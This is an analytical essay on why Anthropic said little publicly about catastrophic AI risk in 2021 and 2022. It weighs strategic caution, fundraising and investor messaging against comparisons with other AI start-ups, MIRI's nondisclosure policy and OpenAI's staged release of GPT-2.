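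He had watched people he worked with come to depend on a crowd's approval, which he said could destroy a person's mind and sometimes their soul. He wanted to protect his ability to think differently from other people. His example was researchers known on Twitter as sceptics of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Some of them seemed to have changed their minds as the technology improved, but they could not change their online personas.

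Amodei also told Patel that he disliked how people treat competition between companies as a contest between their leaders. He wanted people to think about "the nameless, bureaucratic institution and its incentives" rather than about him, because a friendly face can be misleading.

Patel had asked about Amodei himself, and Amodei explained only his own habits. A chief executive can stay off Twitter while the company still publishes, as Anthropic had done with Core Views five months earlier. His wish for people to judge the institution was, if anything, a reason for Anthropic to say more in 2021 and 2022, because outsiders could hardly assess its incentives without knowing what it feared, what it had built and why it was holding that back.

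The point about changing one's mind is more helpful, because a chief executive who became famous in 2021 for predicting disaster would have found it awkward to admit later that progress had stalled. Amodei was also less certain then than he sounds now. He told Patel that when he looked at GPT-3 and Anthropic's early models, he was not sure how much further it made sense to enlarge them, and wondered whether more reinforcement learning would be a better use of effort. He said he had been right about some things and wrong about most.

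Amodei was also not simply shy. As a student at the California Institute of Technology in 2003, he used the campus newspaper to scold his classmates for opposing the coming Iraq war in principle but refusing to give it "one millisecond of their time", according to a July 2025 profile in the industry newsletter Big Technology.

The same profile suggests a motive that Amodei did not mention to Patel. Some of his colleagues at OpenAI thought he was too concerned with keeping the technology's potential secret and with involving the government. Their criticism is useful evidence of strategic caution because they disliked the habit and were describing the time before Anthropic existed. Amodei's own conduct also supports this explanation. In the late 2010s he wrote a memo on the "big blob of compute", arguing that progress in AI depends mainly on a few ingredients such as computing power, model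 size and the amount of data. He told Patel that he still had not published it, though by then he thought nobody would learn anything new from it.

Secrecy about what AI can do is hard to separate from silence about its dangers, though they are not quite the same. Anyone who warns that AI could overpower humanity is also saying that AI will be extremely powerful, and a rival or an investor may pay attention only to the power. The founders have given a reason of this kind for withholding Claude, but they did not use it in Core Views or these interviews to explain why they said so little about catastrophe.

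Amodei has kept to part of what he told Patel. When he defended Anthropic on X (formerly Twitter) in August 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) still described the post as rare. He has been less successful at keeping attention off himself. He publishes long essays on a website that carries his name, and in 2025 he quarrelled openly with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia.

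### Reasons for saying little about the benefits

In October 2024 Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, described how powerful AI might cure diseases and reduce poverty. He began by explaining why he and Anthropic had not talked much about such benefits before. His four reasons apply to the risks in different degrees:

| Why he said little about benefits | Does it also apply to risks? |
|---|---|
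| Markets will probably deliver many of the benefits anyway, while people's actions can greatly change the risks. | No. It is a reason to talk about risks more. |
| A company that praises its own technology sounds like a propagandist. | Partly. A frightening warning can also advertise how powerful a product is. |
| Some people talk about advanced AI like prophets leading their people to salvation. | Yes. A prophet of doom can sound just as grandiose. |
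| Talk of uploaded minds and space exploration makes serious claims seem unreal. | Yes. So does talk of machines wiping out humanity. |

In a footnote to another long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei himself wrote that prophecies of salvation and of doom are unhelpful for basically the same reasons. He also complained that some of the least sensible people became the most prominent when public worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024. In his view, they used language that sounded like religion or science fiction and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence, and a backlash was bound to follow.

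A dislike of sounding like a prophet fits the careful way he described existential risk on the podcast in March 2022. But it is a reason to choose words carefully rather than to stay quiet, and Core Views shows that Anthropic could discuss catastrophe in a sober tone.

The 2024 essay's description of Anthropic also doesn't match how the company presented itself in 2021. Amodei wrote that he and Anthropic talked a lot about risks and little about benefits, but the company's first two funding announcements did not mention catastrophe. If the founders had followed the reasoning in the first row of the table at that time, they would have put the dangers first.

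### "More forcefully, more publicly"

By mid-2025 Amodei had predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, attacked a proposed ten-year ban on AI regulation in The New York Times, and called for limits on chip exports to China. Fortune (2025) called him "outspoken about AI's risks", and six months later Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) ranked him among the most vocal business leaders on the subject.

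On Big Technology Podcast (2025), Alex Kantrowitz asked Amodei why he had become more outspoken. Amodei answered that as AI systems became more powerful, he had wanted to say what he believed "more forcefully, more publicly". He said that problems that once seemed distant, from national security to employment, were now close. He thought most people could not see this because they misjudge exponential growth. If something doubles every six months, it is only one-sixteenth of the way to a given size two years before reaching it, so it looks too small to matter.

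He said he and Anthropic had a "duty to warn the world", even though nobody could be sure what would happen. He put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at 20 or 25 per cent. If they did, he said, everyone would make fun of his warnings, and he was "totally fine with that". This is at least consistent with what he had told Patel about not depending on a crowd's approval, although he now drew the opposite conclusion about how much to say in public.

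In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that he wanted to "jolt people awake". He told Patel in a second interview, in early 2026, that he had written it so that policymakers, economists and national security officials might act faster. He also worried that powerful AI might be a year or two away while the average person had no idea.

He was still more guarded in public than at work. Every two weeks he spoke frankly to Anthropic's staff, by then about 2,500 people. Outside the company, he said, a leader often needs "defensive communication" because the world is full of people who interpret things in bad faith. He was talking about 2026, but this is the closest he has come to explaining why the staff heard things that the public did not.

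Others at Anthropic became even blunter. After an engineer resigned in September 2026 and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger, by then its head of alignment science, replied on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade, Newport reported in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

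Amodei presents his and Anthropic's approach as consistent over time. He wrote in 2026 that he had always tried to tell the truth about AI and was now doing so "more explicitly and with greater urgency". In a footnote he added that Anthropic had argued for a cautious, evidence-based approach both when worry about AI was popular and when it was not. That may be a fair description of its policy proposals since 2023, but it does not cover 2021 and 2022, when Anthropic barely raised AI risk with the general public.

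His 2025 explanation is the most persuasive account of why he became more outspoken. It covers the company as well as him, and it agrees with Anthropic's Core Views, which in March 2023 described most of the staff as "increasingly convinced" that rapid progress would continue. It explains the original silence less well. Many people at Anthropic had thought very rapid progress quite likely since the discovery of scaling laws, before the company existed, and they could have told the public so in 2021, along with any doubts they still had.

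## Was the quiet a way of raising money?

None of the reasons Anthropic's founders have given for their silence involves money. But large models are expensive to train, and the company raised $704 million in the two years when it told the public least.

A sceptic could argue that saying little in public allowed Anthropic to reassure, in private, each of the two kinds of investor it needed. Wealthy people who feared AI wanted a careful company that would not speed up a race, while ordinary investors, such as venture capital funds and Google, wanted one that would compete and make money. A public promise to hold back might have put off the ordinary investors, and a public plan to compete would have put off the worried ones, along with many of the researchers Anthropic hoped to hire.

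If the quiet was a way of raising money, we would expect Anthropic to have told the two groups different things at about the same time, and to have avoided publishing any firm promise that both could read. The other explanations do not predict this. A company that kept quiet for fear of starting a race would give all its investors the same reasons in confidence, and would stay quiet even when that cost it money. A young company with little to announce would probably be vague with everyone.

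### The first investors

Anthropic named five backers when it announced its Series A, and Anthropic named six for its Series B:

| | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Date of announcement | 28 May 2021 | April 2022 |
| Amount | $124 million | $580 million |
| Lead investor | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | Sam Bankman-Fried, chief executive of FTX |
| Other named investors | James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, Center for Emerging Risk Research | Caroline Ellison, Nishad Singh, James McClave, Jaan Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research |

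Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and is one of the largest donors to effective altruist causes. Schmidt used to run Google. Ellison ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and Nishad Singh was an executive at FTX.

About $500 million of the Series B came from Bankman-Fried's company FTX, which was 86 per cent of the round and 71 per cent of everything Anthropic raised in the two years. According to a court filing described by Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, an FTX subsidiary called Clifton Bay paid the money in October 2021. If that date is right, Anthropic had most of its Series B about six months before it announced the round. Tallinn later wrote that FTX's shares carried no votes.

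Many of these investors already believed that AI could be catastrophic and did not need press coverage to persuade them. Tallinn had given money to AI safety for years, and describes his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. Around the time he invested in Anthropic, he discussed the decision with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the field's best-known pessimists. Tallinn worried that his money would look like approval. Wei Dai, a computer scientist from the same circles, turned down a chance to invest, partly for that reason. He also thought that owning shares might bias him in Anthropic's favour.

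Anthropic could raise money from people who already knew the argument about existential risk, so it did not need publicity. That does not explain why it would avoid publicity. Tallinn would hardly have refused to invest because a press release mentioned human extinction. If Anthropic stayed quiet to help raise money, it must have been thinking of other investors, or of later ones.

Tallinn's account suggests that Anthropic was not trying hard to please other investors in 2021. He believes the founders could easily have raised as much from venture capital funds, perhaps on better terms, but did not want the funds' interest in profit to shape their early strategy. He was defending his investment against critics when he wrote this, so he had a reason to play down how much his money mattered. But he also said that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and the later history of the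 industry supports that claim.

Tallinn thought it plausible that well-known safety-minded investors had helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he was not sure. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most early employees came from the AI safety community. The company therefore had to persuade its backers and its future staff that it would not make the race worse.

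### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

The argument over what Anthropic had told them began in March 2024, when the company released Claude 3 and announced that the models set "new industry benchmarks". Some people in AI safety were surprised because they thought Anthropic had promised not to do this.

Moskovitz said Amodei had given him the impression that Anthropic was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, then described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. Gwern had understood that Anthropic would spend heavily on models at or beyond the frontier and use them for safety research, but would give outsiders only its second-best models. It would catch up only after another company released something better. This would keep Anthropic relevant without driving the race.

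A critic of Anthropic later added that Nishad Singh had the same impression as Moskovitz, and that its leaders had made the promise to many people, including possible recruits. The critic did not say how he knew, and his claim is much weaker evidence than a first-hand account.

Gwern's account is the most useful because it has a date and describes a policy in some detail. It also fits what Anthropic was doing that month, when it had a strong but unreleased chatbot. And there is no sign that Amodei was asking Gwern for money. But Gwern described the conversation about 17 months later, after Core Views had given the public a similar explanation, and could have remembered it as clearer than it was.

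Anthropic's staff have mostly replied that this was a plan rather than a promise. Evan Hubinger, who joined after Gwern's conversation, recalled trying to understand the company's strategy before he took the job. He never got the impression that Anthropic would refuse to advance the state of the art. The strategy seemed to him more "amorphous", in that the company would think carefully about when to release models and would advance capabilities to do safety research.

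Other employees told a critic at a social event that the company had never explicitly committed to avoiding the frontier, though doing so might have been one of its "de facto strategic priorities" a couple of years earlier. The critic remembered people agreeing that Moskovitz's belief was "kinda weird" and then changing the subject. In another exchange, a critic said that someone at Anthropic had confidently described the idea as widespread in 2022. A colleague who had joined in 2023 saw the private message behind this claim and thought the critic had misdescribed it. The colleague wrote that people at Anthropic did talk about being careful with releases, but that these were "just general thoughts about strategy".

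One commenter defended the Claude 3 launch, arguing that Anthropic had not advanced the frontier much, whatever its announcement claimed. On most tests Claude 3 did little better than the original GPT-4, which was a year old, and it did worse than a newer version of GPT-4. OpenAI presumably also had a stronger model that it hadn't released.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Hubinger was talking largely about what Anthropic would build, whereas Moskovitz and Gwern were talking about what it would release. A company can advance the frontier internally and still let others release first, which is what Gwern described. Both sides also accept that people at Anthropic used to talk about restraint in releasing models, but they disagree about whether anyone was entitled to rely on that talk.

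*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives some support to the idea that restraint really was the strategy for a time. Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in 2026, writes that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing ahead as desirable. Zarkesh joined only in October 2024 and must have learned about the early years from others, but this account still makes it less likely that Amodei invented the policy to please donors.

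An investor who hears "we don't plan to go first" may take it as a promise, and a chief executive who needs money has little reason to correct the mistake. Nobody has published an email or contract containing the words Amodei used. He may have spoken loosely, changed his mind as the industry changed, or let his listeners believe something he knew was too strong.

The dispute gives the fundraising explanation some support, because at least one large investor came away with a firmer assurance than Anthropic ever gave the public. If the company had put its release policy in the Series B announcement, people could have held it to the exact words, and commercial investors would have seen them too. However, any commercial investor could have heard the idea elsewhere. In an early statement that critics often quote, one of Anthropic's leaders said the company should not "ramp up excitement or hype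 about giant models" and should work with models reasonably close to the state of the art.

### FTX, Google and the need for revenue

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Anthropic had already received FTX's $500 million but could expect nothing more from its largest backer. The managers of the bankrupt company took over the shares, and in early 2024 they asked a court for permission to sell them, The Block reported. New investors had by then diluted the stake to 7.84 per cent, but it was worth about $1.4 billion, according to CryptoSlate's *FTX files motion to offload $1.4 billion stake in AI startup Anthropic*.

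Anthropic was already dealing with Google, a large commercial investor, before FTX, its most famous backer, went bankrupt in November 2022. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that the two companies had signed the first version of a side letter, an agreement about Google's rights, in October 2022, when FTX still looked solvent. These dates do not fit the explanation that Anthropic turned to Google because it had lost its rich believers.

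Google invested $300 million in Anthropic in late 2022 for a stake of about 10 per cent, according to a Financial Times report cited by DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication. The investment became public only the following February, after the news leaked. Amodei then said he was "thrilled" to work with Google's cloud business, which would supply computing power for training. Mollman (2023) reported in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger* that the deal could value Anthropic at about $5 billion, but $300 million for a tenth of the company implies only about $3 billion. The higher figure may come from the further fundraising that Anthropic was reportedly negotiating at the time.

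In return, Google received non-voting shares and no board seat, though it gained a right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on important business matters. The Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Google did not have material influence over the company. It assessed the partnership as it stood in 2024, and its published decision omits several terms for commercial confidentiality. Still, these are not the terms of a desperate company, and they do not suggest that Google could have ordered Anthropic to keep quiet about danger.

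October 2022 is the best month to look for the double message that the fundraising explanation predicts. According to Gwern, Amodei was saying then that Anthropic would let others release better models first. That same month, Anthropic signed an agreement with Google, which presumably hoped to profit from Anthropic's models. We don't know what Amodei told Google. He may have told it the same thing, and Google might not have minded, since it had been slow to release its own chatbot. If letters or slides from that month show him promising Google an early launch, the fundraising explanation would be much stronger.

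Ivan Vendrov writes in his memoir that he joined Anthropic hoping to help decide how it could use its models to benefit people. By November, he recalls, the company had already made most of those decisions and was going after "boring use cases like automating customer support". The plan, as he describes it, was for the revenue to help Anthropic raise more money, train bigger models and do more research.

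If Vendrov remembers the month correctly, Anthropic was planning to sell its technology before ChatGPT came out at the end of November. This casts some doubt on Tom Brown's recollection that the founders did not know whether they wanted a product. It casts less doubt on Amodei's claim that he was waiting for someone else to start the race, because a tool that answers a shop's customers would attract far less attention than a public chatbot. Dull products may even have appealed to the founders because they could bring in money without causing much excitement.

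Vendrov also tells two stories that make personal greed an unlikely motive. A recruiter asked him to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity and said that all the co-founders had done so. Later, when a sushi chef came to the office for an evening, one co-founder complained on Slack that it set the wrong tone. "We're not here to get rich and eat caviar," he wrote, and suggested rice and beans. The founders could still have wanted a lot of money for the company. In the plan Vendrov describes, Anthropic needed money to keep studying large models, so a founder could work hard to please investors and still think of it as safety work.

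### The 2023 investor presentation

In April 2023, a month after Anthropic published Core Views, TechCrunch obtained a presentation the company had prepared for investors. Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend about $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the best AI of the day, and wrote that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". It also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

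Anthropic told the public something close to what it told investors about how powerful it expected AI to become. It wrote in Core Views that most or all knowledge work might be automatable in the not-too-distant future. The messages differed on competition. Anthropic publicly warned about races and said it did not wish to speed up progress in capabilities, while privately offering investors a stake in a race that a few companies might win for good.

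This is the clearest documented case of Anthropic telling commercial investors something that would have alarmed its safety-minded supporters, but it happened after the quiet had ended. That same spring, Anthropic was saying on its public website that AI might be catastrophic, and it still expected investors to put in billions. By then, at least, it evidently did not think it had to keep quiet about danger to raise money. It may have been less confident in 2021, when it had no product and no ChatGPT to point to.

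### Danger as a sales pitch

Keeping a striking chatbot from the public also makes it harder to raise money, since investors look for users and revenue. Anthropic could reduce this disadvantage by showing Claude to investors without releasing it, just as it let Y Combinator use it on Slack. Google invested before Claude's public launch. But a company that cared mainly about its next funding round would probably have wanted to show investors customers as well.

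Critics usually accuse AI companies of the opposite, talking about danger in order to sell. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* presents Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as a masterpiece of this kind of pitch. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, the interviewer told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of its mission "all marketing". If talk of danger does attract investors, Anthropic gave up a good way of attracting them by keeping quiet in 2021 and 2022.

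Anthropic could have kept quiet to raise money in 2021 and spoken up for the same reason in 2023. In 2021 its few wealthy investors already believed in AI risk and didn't need to be persuaded, while in 2023 a frightening message helped it stand out from OpenAI and Google. But if a critic treats both silence and speech as fundraising, neither can count against the accusation. The critic needs other evidence, such as a record of Anthropic changing its message to suit the investor.

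Nolan notes that Anthropic's 2026 prospectus warned ordinary investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz was unimpressed because the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems with controlling AI as routine. He thought Anthropic was trying to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

His reading fits the fundraising explanation, since it suggests the company still softens its message when asking the general public for money. The warning is weak evidence of candour, because American law requires companies to disclose serious risks before selling shares. But it did not scare off investors who read it. They valued Anthropic at about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day of trading.

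## Was Anthropic any quieter than similar companies and safety researchers?

Most of Anthropic's silence looks ordinary compared with that of similar companies and safety researchers, so strategic caution and fundraising may not be needed to explain it. Young technology companies often have no product and give few interviews, and many AI safety researchers were reluctant to campaign in public in 2021 and 2022. But few start-ups keep a finished chatbot off the market, and several of Anthropic's founders had warned much more publicly about a much weaker model in 2019.

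### Other AI companies at the same age

The table compares Anthropic's early years with those of seven other AI companies.

| Company | Start | Early products | Press | Public statements on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | None before Google bought it in January 2014 | Very little until the sale | A co-founder discussed human extinction on a specialist website in 2011 |
| Cohere | 2019 | Language models for businesses, 2021 | Mostly business news | Mainly misuse and bias |
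| Anthropic | January 2021 | None until March 2023 | Funding news, few interviews | Catastrophe, but only to people who followed AI safety |
| Character.AI | November 2021 | Public chatbots, September 2022 | Interviews after the launch | Mainly a warning that its characters make things up |
| Adept | Early 2022 | A video demonstration, September 2022 | News of its launch and demonstration | Presented its approach as a safe route to general AI |
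| Inflection | March 2022 | The chatbot Pi, May 2023 | Interviews with its well-known founders | A co-founder's book on the dangers of AI, September 2023 |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | None in its first year | Wide coverage, few interviews | Safety in its name, but few details |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | A tool for adapting models, October 2025 | Wide coverage of its funding | Promises to prevent misuse and share safety methods |

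Anthropic took 26 months to launch a product. That is slow for this group of companies, but Cohere took about two years and DeepMind sold nothing in its first three years.

DeepMind is the closest match to Anthropic. Shane Legg, one of its founders, said in a 2011 interview on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, that AI was the danger that worried him most this century. But the company's website was nearly empty, and few people outside the field knew of DeepMind until Google bought it. LessWrong readers in 2011, like listeners to the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2022, could learn of a founder's fear that newspaper readers never heard about.

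Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, has been secretive about its research but open about its purpose. When it launched in 2024, it announced that safe superintelligence would be its first product and that it would sell nothing before then. Anthropic could have been as open about its fears in May 2021 without revealing any research. But by 2024 most people had heard of ChatGPT and knew that some scientists feared AI, so Sutskever's company had much less to explain.

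Character.AI is the most awkward comparison for Anthropic. Its founders had left Google, which would not release a chatbot they had built there. They opened their own to the public in September 2022, when their company was ten months old. This was only weeks after the latest likely date of Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back. The launch shows that a young company could run a public chatbot in 2022 if it had prepared for one. It also did not start a race, but rivals may not have seen it as a threat because Character.AI offered conversations with invented characters rather than a general assistant.

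The table includes only companies that are well known today. It leaves out any start-up that stayed quiet and then failed, so quiet beginnings are probably more common than the table suggests.

### Why young companies keep quiet

Anthropic had nothing to sell in 2021, so an article could not have brought it customers, and might have led to questions it was not ready to answer. Publicity can still help with hiring and fundraising, but founders can often do both through people they already know.

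Secrecy also protects ideas from rivals. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers cannot judge the value of information until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay for it. A young company has the same problem with its plans, so it tends to explain them privately to investors and recruits. This could explain Anthropic's silence about its models and methods, but not its silence about catastrophe, since the basic argument for AI risk had been in print for years and could have taught a rival nothing new.

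Keeping quiet can also help people concentrate. *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), a strategy paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment, says that many start-up founders had found "stealth mode" very useful for focus. This evidence is second-hand, and founders whose secrecy ended badly are less likely to recommend it. But the claim fits Daniela Amodei's statement at Anthropic's launch that the team would concentrate on research for a few months.

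A shortage of staff is a weaker excuse for Anthropic. Weights & Biases' *Jack Clark — Building Trustworthy AI Systems*, an interview from Clark's years at OpenAI, introduces him as OpenAI's strategy and communications director and a former Bloomberg reporter. Anthropic therefore had a founder who knew how newsrooms work and had run communications at a better-known laboratory. It had also raised about three times the $225 million that Inflection raised in 2022, so it could have hired a press team.

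### What safety researchers thought about publicity

Many of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, which had its own habits of keeping quiet. MIRI went further than most in 2018, when it decided to make its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that new results would stay inside the organisation unless someone made a specific case for releasing them.

MIRI mainly worried that an idea meant to make AI safer might also help somebody build a more powerful system. It compared such ideas to probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat in a photograph but helped researchers invent programs that can. The effects of a basic insight might take five or ten years to appear, so nobody could check in advance that it was harmless. Some MIRI researchers had begun to avoid promising lines of thought because they might have to publish them. They reported thinking more freely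 in closed sessions where everyone had agreed to share nothing.

MIRI expected this policy to make it harder to attract researchers, get useful criticism and persuade donors that its work deserved support. It had waited to adopt the policy until money was less of a problem.

Anthropic held back some research for a similar reason, but it still published many of its results, and it told the general public almost nothing about its fears. MIRI was open about its fears even though it hid its results, and the paper that announced the policy calls advanced AI a likely cause of existential catastrophes. MIRI's example makes Anthropic's refusal to publish capabilities research look normal for the field, but it does little to explain the mild language of Anthropic's press releases.

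MIRI had stopped trying to persuade other scientists because it thought plenty of people were already doing so. It also believed that machine learning researchers had begun to take AI risk seriously only after advocates learned to explain it clearly, and that preaching a half-understood idea to serious thinkers did little good. This resembles Anthropic's "show, don't tell", but both organisations were thinking mainly of what other researchers would respect rather than what the public should know.

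Three weeks after ChatGPT came out, Katja Grace, a researcher who runs the project AI Impacts, described a stronger reluctance among people around her who feared human extinction. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) wrote that they had mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing AI down, though they accepted that one should avoid speeding it up. She agreed with another writer that the subject of slowing AI seemed to be under a "quasi-taboo".

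People gave her many reasons for this attitude. Some expected that a campaign would slow only the careful developers and leave the reckless ones ahead. Others thought they could never persuade the public, since they could not even persuade AI professors. Asking for slower progress also felt like a betrayal, because safety researchers had friends at the AI laboratories and wanted those laboratories to keep listening to them.

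Grace disagreed with most of this. She had explained AI risk to Uber drivers and her therapist without much trouble. In a survey, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that AI would destroy humanity, so she thought many of them might welcome more caution. She also pointed out that societies often slow down valuable technologies, such as human cloning and some medical research, for safety or ethical reasons.

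She used a simple game to question the idea that developers have to race. Two players each own ten units of wealth, and each can build powerful AI, at a cost of one unit, or pass. If anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both players lose everything. If they survive, a player who built alone takes the other's ten units. The table shows the average result for you:

| | The other player passes | The other player builds |
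|---|---|---|
| You pass | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

The best choice is to do whatever the other player does. If the other passes, you lose one unit on average by building, so passing is better. If the other builds, you lose less by building too. This result depends on the chance of disaster, $p$. Building alone is worth $9 - 20p$, so if the other player passes, passing is better only when $p$ is above 45 per cent. If the other player builds, building is better as long as $p$ is below 90 per cent. Grace warned that she had made up the numbers, and her point was only that a race is not inevitable.

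Keeping quiet also has a drawback in the game, because two players who would both rather pass may still build if each expects the other to. Grace thought restraint made more sense when combined with talking to the other side. If Anthropic believed the danger was high, it had a reason to tell other developers. But it could do that in private, and they might also have learned from a public warning how powerful the technology was becoming.

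The attitude Grace describes closely fits Anthropic's conduct in 2022. The company held back a model that might have sped up AI development, and it did not campaign for anyone else to slow down. But Grace cautioned that she had seen only part of a large community, and other safety researchers did speak out. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, published essays that treated the destruction of humanity as very likely, though on forums where readers already knew the argument. That summer the philosopher William MacAskill promoted a book in which AI was one of several threats to humanity's future, and effective altruism appeared on the cover of TIME.

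MIRI later changed course completely. Clark reported in his newsletter that it now wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development, and that it thought politicians would act only if they truly understood the danger. Like Anthropic's founders, MIRI spoke out much more in public after ChatGPT.

### Would the press have listened?

Before ChatGPT, newspapers rarely treated AI catastrophe as a current issue. If Anthropic had mentioned human extinction in its 2021 launch announcement, some reporters might have ignored it or laughed at it.

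But reporters were interested when someone gave them a good story. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said publicly that the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and news organisations around the world covered his claim. Anthropic was training or testing its own unreleased chatbot at about that time. Its founders could probably have found an audience for a warning, though perhaps not for a careful one. They had reason to know this after seeing the response to OpenAI's warning about GPT-2.

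### The founders' louder past: GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark signed the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI said it would release only a much smaller version because people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others, or produce abuse and spam.

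This was a warning about misuse and did not mention human extinction. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could copy the model, and hoped to give everyone time to discuss the consequences first. The company had written in its charter the year before that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing.

OpenAI then released the model in four steps over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and let four universities and research centres study the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell, for example, tested how easily disinformation written by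 the model could fool people.

OpenAI also sought attention for the decision. Clark, Brundage and Amanda Askell, who later joined Anthropic, recorded a long interview on the day of the announcement, according to 80,000 Hours' *whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*. The company testified to Congress about synthetic media. It had also let a few journalists try the full model before the announcement, which annoyed researchers who could not get access. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* includes a tweet in which one of them complained that OpenAI had "intentionally" blown the story up.

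### The charge of hype

Howard (2019) wrote the next day, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, that most academics who worked on language had reacted badly, saying that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be hiding it for publicity. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning professor, told Clark on Twitter that OpenAI was spreading hype and fear and making its work impossible to reproduce. Mark Riedl, another professor, joked that the company got to "talk about saving the world by ramping up the fear of AI". Packt Hub, a technology news site, collected both tweets.

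Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, was more sympathetic. He thought a few months' warning was useful, like the warning security researchers give a software company before they publish a flaw. But he estimated that anyone with about $100,000 could train a similar model, so withholding GPT-2 would not stop a foreign government that wanted to influence an election. It would, however, make it harder for ordinary researchers to understand the model and build defences.

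Some press coverage also exaggerated the warning. OpenAI had written about spam and fake news, but one headline read "Brace for the robot apocalypse". EFF, a digital rights group, quoted it as an example of misinformation about what language models could do. A founder who remembered this could reasonably have expected newspapers to greatly exaggerate a sober statement about catastrophe.

Publicity may even have encouraged people to consider misusing GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues found minimal evidence of actual misuse, but they did find people discussing how to misuse the model. They believed this was due to "media attention following GPT-2's initial release". These people seemed to know little about machine learning, and most of the discussion had died down by May. Clark and Askell were co-authors, so at least two people who later worked at Anthropic had seen evidence in 2019 that a public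 warning could backfire.

OpenAI concluded that the staged release of GPT-2 was worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review, and other developers, including the start-up Hugging Face, held back some of their own language models that year. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that OpenAI later described its handling of GPT-2 as far more cautious than the model's power warranted. Brundage, who had left the company by then, replied that the caution was justified and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it.

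### Did GPT-2 teach the founders to keep quiet?

Five years after the release, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2024) recalled in *Import AI 375* that people had seen it as "weird marketing for a trinket" and its authors as clueless young people making claims about a world they did not understand. He thought OpenAI had predicted the right kinds of misuse but had expected them too soon, and had done too few experiments to support its claims.

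He also suspected that the slow release had sped up the copying it was meant to delay. He thought other groups built and released models like GPT-2 partly to prove OpenAI wrong, and that fewer would have bothered if OpenAI had simply released GPT-2. By his rough calculation, the cost of training such a model fell from perhaps $50,000 in 2019 to about $250 in 2024, so nobody could have controlled the technology for long.

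Clark concluded from this that strong claims need strong evidence, and that people who break with normal practice because of an imagined future should expect a backlash. Both lessons would support a low profile, but he may have reached them only in hindsight. He applied them to the debate about AI regulation in 2024 and did not connect them with Anthropic's silence in 2021 and 2022. No other founder appears to have made that connection in public either.

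One of his lessons even favors release. If withholding GPT-2 encouraged imitators, Anthropic might have done better to release Claude without fuss. In 2022 the founders again withheld a model, but this time they did not announce it, so critics had nothing to call hype and rivals had no public challenge to answer. That would be a sensible response to the GPT-2 episode, but a company that simply feared a race would have done the same.

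### Which parts of the quiet were ordinary?

Many research companies, before and after Anthropic, had no product and gave few interviews. Anthropic's founders discussed extinction only with people who already knew the argument, which was also common. DeepMind's founders had done the same, and Grace's account suggests that many safety researchers still preferred to at the end of 2022. The habit is more surprising in people who had put their names to the GPT-2 announcement, because they already knew how to warn the public about a model and chose not to in 2021.

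Holding back Claude was less typical, though Google also kept LaMDA from the public and OpenAI had an unreleased chatbot for part of 2022. But Google had a profitable business and a reputation to protect, and OpenAI was already selling access to other models. Anthropic had no other product and depended on investors' money. A start-up in that position normally launches its product as soon as it works, as Character.AI did in September 2022.
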